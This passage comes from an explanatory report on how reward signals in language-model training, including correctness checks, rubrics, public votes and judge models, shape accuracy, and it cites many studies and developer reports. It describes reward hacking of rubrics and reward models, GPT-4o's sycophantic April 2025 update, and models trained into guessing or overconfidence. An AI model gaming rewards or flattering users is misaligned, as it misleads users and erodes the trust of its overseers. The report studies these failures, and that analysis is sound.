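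A developer can also express the same information as preferences. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) gives its reward model pairs in which the chosen derivation is correct and the rejected one is incorrect. A reward model that learns from such pairs may still make mistakes, but it does not learn them from raters who found the wrong derivation more convincing.

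*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward on the same starting models, using short factual questions. A judge model checked each answer against a reference answer. One run gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Another used the same scores, except that admitting ignorance earned 0. The results below are averages over four benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the remaining cases, the model declined to answer.

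| Training | Without documents: correct / wrong | With retrieved documents: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% / 53.1% | 37.7% / 54.1% |
| RLHF | 20.7% / 57.8% | 42.9% / 49.6% |
| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 36.7% / 63.3% | 52.2% / 47.7% |
| +1 correct, 0 "I don't know", −1 wrong | 31.0% / 20.5% | 44.4% / 18.8% |

Rewarding correctness raised accuracy more than RLHF did in both settings, and also for a Qwen model. RLHF helped when the model had documents to read, as it also did in the corrected version of the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues. Without documents, RLHF lowered the error rate on the benchmark used for training, but the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 43.9% to 23.3%. These figures are weak evidence about RLHF in general because the paper hardly describes the baseline's preference data or reward model.

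The training algorithm also mattered. The DPO pairs were ranked by correctness, with "I don't know" as the chosen response when the model never found the answer. With retrieved documents, 51.1% of answers were wrong after one round. Three rounds with fresh pairs lowered that share to 31.7%, but a fourth raised it to 42.8%.

Exact rewards in one field don't guarantee accuracy in another. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models, whose developers had relied heavily on rewards for mathematics and code, with their ordinary counterparts. In long factual answers, the reasoning models had a lower share of supported claims: 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% for QwQ-32B against 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. GPT-4o still preferred the reasoning models' answers, by 55% to 45% for the DeepSeek pair and 68% to 32% for the Qwen pair. The models differ in more than these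 rewards, so the comparison doesn't establish what caused the lower accuracy.

### Why a right-or-wrong score rewards guessing

In the Llama run that scored everything except a correct answer as −1, the model stopped declining to answer. Without documents, it had originally declined about 15% of the time. About a third of those cases became correct answers, and the rest became wrong ones.

The reward makes guessing the best strategy. If c is the chance that the model's best guess is right, the average reward for a guess is 2c − 1. The reward for saying "I don't know" is −1, so guessing is better whenever c is above zero. Wei and colleagues credit this argument to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025). It also applies to the many benchmarks that count only correct answers.

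If "I don't know" earns a reward of a instead, guessing has the higher expected reward only when c is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried several values of a on CRAG, their training benchmark, with retrieved documents.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Guessing pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
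| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. Raising the threshold from −1 to 0 reduced correct answers by about 4 points and wrong answers by 20 points, a tradeoff most users would probably accept. Raising it further to +0.5 reduced correct answers by another 6 points and wrong answers by less than 4.

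Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for declining is best, but their measure has the same weights as that reward, since it subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and gives no credit for declining. A hospital might reasonably prefer +0.5. The developer has to choose this number, which no check can determine, because it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

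Raters in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues penalised refusals much more than factual mistakes, although raters could in principle reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. Preferences like these encourage guessing even more strongly than the −1 reward does, because a wrong answer that nobody notices gets a higher reward than an honest refusal.

### Rubrics

Many questions have no single correct answer, but a rubric can list separate criteria that a good answer should meet. In the usual method, described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For the parent who asks about lead in tap water, the criteria might require the reply to say that boiling doesn't remove lead, name a filter that does, and avoid causing needless alarm. Each criterion is easier to judge than overall quality,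 but whoever writes the rubric has to know the chemistry.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics against a strict factual reward. Two commercial models drafted a rubric for each question, and a third model merged the drafts. The coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points the answer covers, plus up to 0.2 for optional points if it covers every required one. The factual reward is 1 if the context or reliable knowledge supports every sentence, and 0 otherwise. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, with other models as judges.

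| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage score | Claims per answer | Creative writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Facts only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Facts, rubric and a small preference term | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The model learned to leave out information when trained with the strict factual reward and to include more when trained with the rubric. A second base model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off between support and coverage. Training with the mixed reward improved every measure over the starting model, but by less than the best single reward for that measure.

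The fall to 9.7% is less serious than it looks, because an answer with 36 claims has more chances to fail than one with 16. If each claim is equally likely to have support, independently of the others, the starting model's 21.4% corresponds to about 91% of claims with support, and the rubric-trained model's 9.7% to about 94%. These are rough estimates, but Wang and colleagues also report that support for individual claims changed much less than the other measures. The rubric may not have made individual claims less reliable, but it did not discourage the model from adding more claims, each of which could lack support.

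Policies also learn to exploit rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. A weak judge may give credit for criteria the response doesn't meet, and using a stronger judge reduces this problem. But the rubric may also omit something important. In that study, strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they compared them as a whole. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and drift from the facts.

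Three proposed remedies act at different stages, but none supplies a criterion that nobody thought to write. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, so a policy gains less from following a fixed template. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a policy starts to exploit them.

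### Errors in the checks

A model can learn the mistakes in the checks used to train it. The judge's instructions in *TruthRL* include the line "Take it as granted that the Ground Truth is always correct." This is sensible for grading, but if the answer key contains an error, training rewards the model for matching it.

Checks can also reject correct answers. One question in *TruthRL* asks how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer is a sentence saying that she never has, and the model answered 0. The judge model accepted this, but a program that looks for matching text would have rejected it. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a simple rule, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly and, by their own score, practically none correctly, and it declined to answer the rest.

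The payoff formula may explain this. If the rule accepts only 40% of correct answers, even a model that is always right averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, less than the 0 it would get for "I don't know". According to the theory of Rad and colleagues, the same rule could still work without the "I don't know" option if it accepted a smaller share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

The source used to check a longer text can be wrong, out of date or incomplete. The method of Tian and colleagues counts a true claim against the response if the Wikipedia article doesn't mention it. Before factuality training, their automatic score for medical answers was 53%, while human evaluators put accuracy at 66%. For biographies, the automatic score was about 9 points too high. The checker must also decide what needs checking. Lin and colleagues tried to exempt sentences such as "Of course", but their classifier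 made enough mistakes that the trained model produced more false claims than before.

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a sound explanation, and the evidence is mixed on whether rewarding only the answer improves the reasoning. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only the choice of answer, the arguments for it stayed unconvincing. In *TruthRL*, however, the share of responses with useful reasoning rose from 50.2% to 56.6% even though the reward ignored the reasoning. Adding a separate reward for reasoning raised the share to 59.1% but slightly lowered the truthfulness score. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) instead checks the facts in each step and adds the average score to the reward for the final answer.

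The errors that remain may also be the hardest to spot. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, collected 2,728 questions about images and measured how often people noticed a wrong answer to each. They then trained models with heavier penalties for mistakes on the questions where people usually missed them. Across three models, accuracy on those questions was 5.8 to 9.7 points higher than after training on accuracy alone. The method requires an answer key and a record of which mistakes people overlook.

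Even a perfect check can't supply knowledge a model lacks. Wang and colleagues asked their models to write biographies without a source to consult. Under every reward they tried, nearly every response still contained at least one unsupported claim, which they attribute to the limits of what the base models knew about the people.

### Tasks without a check

*What Broke & Why* says that programs cannot check most open-ended helpfulness, and this includes more than matters of taste. Advice about a career or a friendship may turn out well or badly, but the result comes long after training and depends on many things besides the advice. A forecast cannot be checked until the outcome is known, and a question on which reliable sources disagree may have no answer. Claims about a user's own life are true or false, but the developer has no record to check them against.

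In many of these cases, a program can still check part of the answer, such as whether a reference exists, a sum is correct or every name in a summary appears in the original, but whether the whole answer is good advice remains a matter of judgement.

Applying a fact check to instructions that don't call for facts can make a model worse at following general instructions. *FLAME* first sorts instructions into those that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. When Lin and colleagues skipped this step and drew fact pairs from every instruction, the accuracy of biographies rose by about two points, but the win rate on general instructions fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

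## Evidence from public votes and released assistants

When no program can check an answer, developers often ask the people who received it to rate it. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a response, and visitors to voting websites can choose between two models' answers. These ratings come from far more people than a laboratory study could recruit, and are about questions people actually wanted answered.

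Public votes also differ from the labels that developers buy. Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions and have a reason to follow the developer's instructions, while users rate answers to their own questions, without pay and by whatever standard they like. Users know best what their questions meant, but they are also the people the answers may flatter.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

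On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, described the training in more detail. Existing models write some of the responses OpenAI uses for fine-tuning, and its reinforcement learning combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers.

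The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction one point above an agreeable falsehood, and the user-feedback reward scores the falsehood one point above the correction. If the primary reward has 60% of the weight and user feedback 40%, the correction scores 0.2 points higher overall. If the weights are 45% and 55%, the falsehood scores 0.1 points higher. For a starting model that gives the falsehood 10% of the time, with β at 0.05, the first mixture reduces that rate to 0.2% and the second raises it to 45%.

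OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically flag sycophancy. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, which it later described as the wrong decision.

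By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, OpenAI had proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it may not discourage false answers, because someone can stay satisfied with a false belief for years.

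The episode is strong evidence that a model can please users in a trial and still behave badly enough for its developer to withdraw it, but much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports training runs that left out one change at a time. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account gives an error rate on factual questions, so the case shows that the model agreed too much but not how much accuracy suffered.

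### From votes to ratings

The best-known public vote takes place on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. Arena says it has collected more than 82 million votes.

The website fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes by logistic regression, giving each model one score for all its answers. It then converts the scores to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The regression can compare two models that were never paired in a vote by using their results against shared opponents.

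This works best when prompts stay similar over time, but they have changed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. When the arena retires a model, its rating still reflects older prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

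The sampling of models also matters. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 the website began to give less weight to battles that appear often, and removed repeated prompts and conversations in which users tried to find out which model they were talking to. The changelog also describes two biases the website found in 2026, after it started turning some ordinary chats into battles. Voters favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. The website added a term to the regression for each bias.

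### Correcting for style

The arena uses the same technique to correct for writing style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four differences between the two answers to the regression: their length and their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For length, the term is

z = (length of left − length of right) / (length of left + length of right)

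Dividing by the two answers' combined length gives a 20-token difference much more weight between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The regression estimates how much each feature affects votes, and the models' scores then reflect the preferences that these features don't explain.

Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

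*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added tone and emoji to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of direct comparisons. After controlling for the other features, however, the estimated effect of a very positive tone was about an eighth of the effect of length, and emoji had almost no effect. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them.

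These are correlations, as both analyses acknowledge. On a mathematics problem, an answer that shows its working is longer and may well be more accurate, so correcting for length can unfairly lower the model's rating. The correction also can't detect errors, so if voters prefer a false answer to a true one of the same length, layout and tone, the corrected rating still rewards the model that wrote the false one.

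### Whether votes follow correctness

Search Arena is a version of the website for models that can search the web. These models cite their sources, so researchers can study the votes more closely. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries over seven weeks. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win, though length mattered only about half as much when the user wanted a simple fact.

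The researchers then tested whether the citations supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model split each answer into claims and compare each claim with the web page cited for it. They added the results to the Bradley-Terry regression.

| Relation of the cited page to the claim | Coefficient | Association with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it | 0.29 | Positive |
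| Irrelevant to it | 0.27 | Positive |
| Contradicts it | – | Not significant |

Citations that didn't support the claim were therefore associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that did. Some of the unsupportive citations linked to loosely related pages, and others accompanied claims that differed subtly from the source. Voters would produce this pattern if they noticed only that a citation was there.

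A model that cites more pages may also write fuller answers, and voters may be rewarding the fuller answers. The result therefore does not show that adding an irrelevant citation would win votes. The finding on contradictions is harder to interpret, because users may overlook contradictions, or 800 conversations may have contained too few to measure their effect. An experiment could settle both points by showing users the same answer with different citations.

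Answers that cited programming sites, blogs and social media also did somewhat better, and those that cited Wikipedia did worse. Some of the losing answers had used an encyclopedia article for a question about recent news, so voters may have had good reason to reject them.

A comparison by Miroyan and colleagues is more encouraging. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. Over 544 battles, neither version had a significant lead overall, but users preferred the searching version for factual questions. Because the citations were hidden, users must have been responding to the text itself. Searching tended to add exact dates, names and figures. These are more often right when they come from a web page, though an invented date would look just as precise.

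Three experts judged 100 of the Search Arena pairs to check whether users were voting at random. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is at least nine percentage points. The researchers don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one, since only the user knows what the prompt was meant to achieve. On LMArena's video leaderboard, other people can vote on the same pair of clips, and votes by the person who wrote the prompt have a separate category.

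Surge AI, a company that sells human labelling, reported a worse result, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 arena votes it reviewed. It has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are unreliable, and the figure depends on how ties count. If every vote named a winner, 48% agreement would be slightly worse than chance, but if ties were a third option, it would be better than chance. But the company's complaint that users reward answers that merely look competent fits the laboratory evidence, including Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, which tested raters on deliberately flawed answers.

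### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The version that developers could download was a different model. After users complained that Maverick behaved differently elsewhere, LMArena published over 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

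In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it tests many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. It adds that Meta had labelled this one experimental but had not said that its results didn't apply to the public model.

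*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the variant fell from second to fifth place with style control. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. The ranks exaggerate the difference, because many models had nearly the same score. But two versions of one model are a better comparison than two unrelated models, and the large gap suggests that tuning for preference can raise a model's rank by many places. The variant stayed near the top even with style control, so voters probably liked something about it that counts of words and headings miss.

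Nobody published an accuracy comparison of the two versions, so the dispute doesn't show that the tuning introduced errors. A public vote can also miss a weakness that voters have no way to test. The Decoder reports that on a test of long stories, Maverick answered 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chatbot Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens, so voters couldn't have tested either model on stories that long.

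### Choosing and training models by votes

Singh and colleagues identified 27 private Meta models on the arena leading up to the Llama 4 release, and the experimental Maverick was one of many. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score is applying best-of-n sampling to whole models, and some of the winner's lead will be due to luck.

Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same model twice to measure how much luck affected its score. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these scores lie within each other's margins of error, but a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from the error until new votes correct it.

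The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena calls the simulated spread between variants arbitrary. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a 50% win rate to about 52%, and expects it to disappear as more votes come in.

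However, new votes remove only the effect of luck on a variant's score. If the variant won because people like long answers, its score will stay high. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best models is good, which is true if "best" means most preferred.

Singh and colleagues also trained on arena data directly. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures and used GPT-4o to judge each resulting model against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

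| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. The experiment was controlled, so the arena data caused the change. LMArena rightly notes, though, that no people voted in it. ArenaHard results correlate closely with arena rankings across existing models, but a model tuned on arena data might not gain as much with real voters. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the arena, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

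Arena's *Product Changelog* records that since July 2026 the company has also ranked models with reward models fitted to millions of its users' preferences. This is faster than waiting for votes, but a developer could tune a model much more intensively against such a score than against live voters, which risks the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

Arena has also begun to measure what models do. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signals such as retries, file downloads and user disapproval. An index added in October counts unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion in real sessions. These measures record failures that a satisfied user might never notice, though none measures sycophancy directly.

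Behavioural signals need checking as well. One Agent Arena score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. This gave models that made more mistakes more chances to pass and gave no credit for being right the first time. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge.

### Confidence after preference training

A vote or a thumbs-up also doesn't show whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it gives its answer a 70% probability.

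The best-known measurement of calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On a subset of MMLU, the pretrained model's confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and the post-trained model's by about seven. A released assistant can therefore be worse calibrated than the model it came from, but the comparison covers all of post-training and can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

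The closed-form solution suggests how preferences could contribute to overconfidence. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a 70% probability and is right 70% of the time. Raters can't tell whether the favourite is correct, but they choose it 55% of the time whether or not it is, perhaps because it sounds more familiar. At β = 0.1, training raises the model's confidence to about 95%, but its favourite answer doesn't change, so it is still right only 70% of the time.

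A developer with an answer key could measure this overconfidence and learn to treat a stated 95% as 70%. Users of a chat assistant usually see only the wording, without probabilities. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, an assertive tone was one of the things that made crowdworkers miss factual mistakes.

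## What developers report about combining preferences with checks

The more detailed technical reports that developers have published since 2024 describe training that combines preferences with checks. A program scores the answers it can test, usually in mathematics and code, and a reward model or judge model scores the rest.

Lambert sorts the methods by purpose. Instruction tuning teaches a model the format of an answer. Preference training mostly shapes the model's style and, to a lesser extent, improves its ability. Verifiable rewards improve performance on tasks a program can check. Developers disagree about the order of these stages and about who should supply the preferences.

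### Nemotron-4 and Llama 3

Nemotron-4 340B, described in a 2024 NVIDIA report, is an early example of a large model whose post-training data was more than 98% synthetic. People supplied about 20,000 examples, half for instruction tuning and half for the reward model and preference training. For the reward model and preference examples, annotators rated correctness separately from helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward model learned to predict all five ratings.

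To build preference pairs, NVIDIA checked responses against a known answer or with a program where one existed. For other prompts, it used a language model to pick the better response, and later switched to the reward model. On a set of hard chat comparisons, the reward model picked the better response 87% of the time and the language model 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Meta gave people a larger role in training Llama 3, according to its 2024 report. In each of six rounds, annotators compared responses from the latest models, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. Meta used the reward model to select responses for fine-tuning, then trained the fine-tuned model on recent comparisons with DPO. Collecting new comparisons in every round kept the reward model's training data close to the answers the latest models were giving.

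Meta found that training its largest model on programs the model had written did not help and could make it worse. So Meta ran and tested the programs, and had the model revise the ones that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. To check facts, Meta wrote questions from passages in the pretraining data and compared the model's answers with those passages. Where the model kept giving detailed but wrong answers, Meta trained it to decline.

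### Why DeepSeek-R1 used reward models so late

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a sharper division in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in Nature. They trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. They avoided a neural reward model because the policy might learn to exploit it during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would take more computing power and complicate the process.

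The released model, R1, did use reward models. BestHub's *How DeepSeek‑R1’s Reinforcement Learning Earned a Nature Cover* summarises its four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on thousands of dialogue examples.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rule-based rewards.
3. Large-scale fine-tuning on reasoning, writing, question answering and code.
4. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards and, near the end, reward models for helpfulness and safety.

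The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, so it did not directly reward or penalize the reasoning before the summary. Its training labels were synthetic. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair of responses four times, with the order of the responses varied, and DeepSeek kept about 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

DeepSeek used these two reward models only in the last 400 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. The KL penalty would have given little protection. BestHub lists a coefficient of 0.001, and with a β that small, a 0.01-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000 in the closed-form solution. This figure is only a rough guide, because DeepSeek's algorithm rescales rewards and stops long before reaching that solution, but it suggests that early stopping was the main limit on over-optimisation.

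The last stage raised R1's scores by about 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard, two sets of general prompts on which models judge the answers. Mathematics and code improved only slightly, although the stage still used checks to reward them. This fits Lambert's description of preference training as mostly a matter of style, but the stage combined several rewards, so the gains can't be attributed to the preference models alone.

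Emma Jordan, a reinforcement learning researcher, makes a similar distinction in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. She considers human reading preferences an imperfect use of reward-based training because they are subjective, whereas mathematics and code have verifiable answers. Raters also misjudge even questions that have a correct answer.

### Kimi K2's self-critique

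The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), an earlier Kimi model and specialist in-house models generated candidate responses for instruction tuning, and judge models or people filtered them.

Moonshot also produced synthetic examples of tool use. It collected more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. Other models played the users, a simulator returned the tools' results, and a judge kept only the attempts that met the task's rubric. Because simulations are imperfect, Moonshot added environments that ran real code and tests.

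Moonshot then used checks in reinforcement learning wherever it could build them. Mathematics problems had known answers, and programming problems had unit tests, some written by people. A program checked whether responses followed instructions such as length limits, and a judge assessed vaguer instructions. A separate check looked for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Another judge flagged factual claims that the supplied context did not support.

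For tasks such as creative writing, K2 judged its own responses. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* gives a research report as another example of a task usually considered impossible to verify. The procedure works as follows:

1. During instruction tuning, K2 learns to judge responses from open and in-house preference datasets.
2. In reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to an open-ended prompt.
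3. Acting as a critic, K2 compares them in pairs against written rubrics, and the resulting ranking supplies the reward.
4. K2 also answers prompts that have a check, and Moonshot uses the results to keep updating the critic.

The continuing updates give the critic outside information that ordinary self-rewarding lacks. If the critic overrates long derivations, updates from failed mathematics answers can correct this, and the correction may carry over to essays because the critic uses the same parameters to judge both. Moonshot expects this transfer to ground the critic's more subjective judgements.

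The same transfer could also carry a misleading cue to other tasks. Suppose that in mathematics, the more confident of two answers is correct 70% of the time. A critic that learned only from tone would give the more confident answer a bonus of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. On medical questions, the confident answer might be correct only 40% of the time, but the critic would still apply the bonus, and training at β = 1 would more than double the odds that the model gives the confident answer. The checks show that the critic works on the tasks they cover, but its accuracy on other tasks depends on whether the same cues indicate quality there.

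The critic's three core rubrics add to this concern because none directly assesses whether the answer is true. They cover clarity, conversational engagement and an objective tone without flattery. Two stricter rules forbid opening compliments and sentences that explain why the response is good, both of which may please a judge without helping the user.

Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers. They penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation, so K2 may overstate its certainty. This could make mistakes harder to catch, as an assertive tone did in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

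The update rule for the policy resembles the RLHF objective. For each response, Moonshot minimises the square of

r − r̄ − τ · log(π / π_old)

Here r̄ is the average reward for the sampled responses, π_old is the policy that wrote them, and τ plays the role of β. The expression is zero when the new probability equals the old one times e^((r − r̄)/τ), which is nearly the closed-form solution from RLHF. But π_old is the previous policy rather than the original model, so τ limits each update but not the total drift, and a persistent error in the critic can compound. Moonshot also penalised responses that exceeded a token budget, which limits excessive length, and kept training on hand-selected examples, which limits forgetting. Both are common side effects.

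### From specialists to one model in DeepSeek-V4

The Kimi critic still compares responses in pairs, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further in replacing the standard reward model. DeepSeek first trains specialists in different fields, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. On tasks that are easy to verify, rules or test cases determine the reward. For harder-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek has replaced reward models that output only a score with the policy itself, which evaluates responses against rubrics. DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to judge.

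DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations and gives "highly robust scoring", because the judge can reason about the answer. *JudgeBench* supports part of this, since more reasoning made o3-mini a better judge. But a judge that shares its parameters with the policy may share the policy's misconceptions, and DeepSeek reports neither the judge's error rate nor a comparison with a separate judge.

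DeepSeek then combines more than ten specialists through on-policy distillation. In this method, the student generates the text instead of the teacher, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every point. Lambert says this teaches the student to recover from its own mistakes, which it might never encounter in the teacher's text. The method also gives feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole response.

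With teachers π₁, π₂ and so on, the student minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences from them:

w₁ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ · KL(π ‖ π₂) + …

If the weights sum to one, the best student gives each answer a probability proportional to π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · …. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a teacher trained on checked answers gets it wrong 2% of the time, while a teacher trained on preferences gets it wrong 60% of the time. The student is then wrong about 15% of the time with equal weights, and about 3% of the time with 90% of the weight on the first teacher.

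The student model's accuracy therefore depends on which specialist teaches it each subject. DeepSeek intends the mathematics specialist to teach mathematics and the programming specialist to teach code. A question about lead in drinking water has no obvious teacher, and if a general chat specialist answers it, the student learns that specialist's errors. Distillation keeps rewards from interfering with each other during specialist training, but it adds no new check on the answers.

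The same report shows how selection can occur by accident. DeepSeek's computing cluster may interrupt a response. Restarting interrupted responses from the beginning would favour short ones, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption. If the risk of interruption were 10% per 1,000 tokens, 90% of 1,000-token responses would finish, but only 35% of 10,000-token ones. DeepSeek avoids this bias by saving every token and resuming where the model stopped.

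The table compares the five pipelines.

| Model | Main source of responses | Source of preferences | Main checks | Order of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Other models and earlier versions | Judge model, then a reward model fitted to human ratings | Known answers, format tests | Instruction tuning, then several rounds of preference training |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Latest Llama models | People | Running code, source passages | Six rounds of reward modelling, fine-tuning and DPO |
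| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek models | DeepSeek-V3 | Mathematics, code, logic | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each twice |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Earlier Kimi and specialist models | K2, after training on preference datasets | Mathematics, logic, code, some instructions | Instruction tuning, then reinforcement learning with all rewards |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Specialists and the final model | The policy itself, using rubrics | Rules and test cases | Separate specialists, then distillation |

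Other developers have adopted parts of these methods. Lambert lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models that use newer forms of distillation. Cursor, which makes programming software, applied a variant to its Composer 2.5 model. A judge inserts a hint wherever it finds a common bug in the model's attempts. The model then learns to assign probabilities as if it had seen the hint, while other rewards depend on whether the code works.

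### What the scores can and cannot attribute

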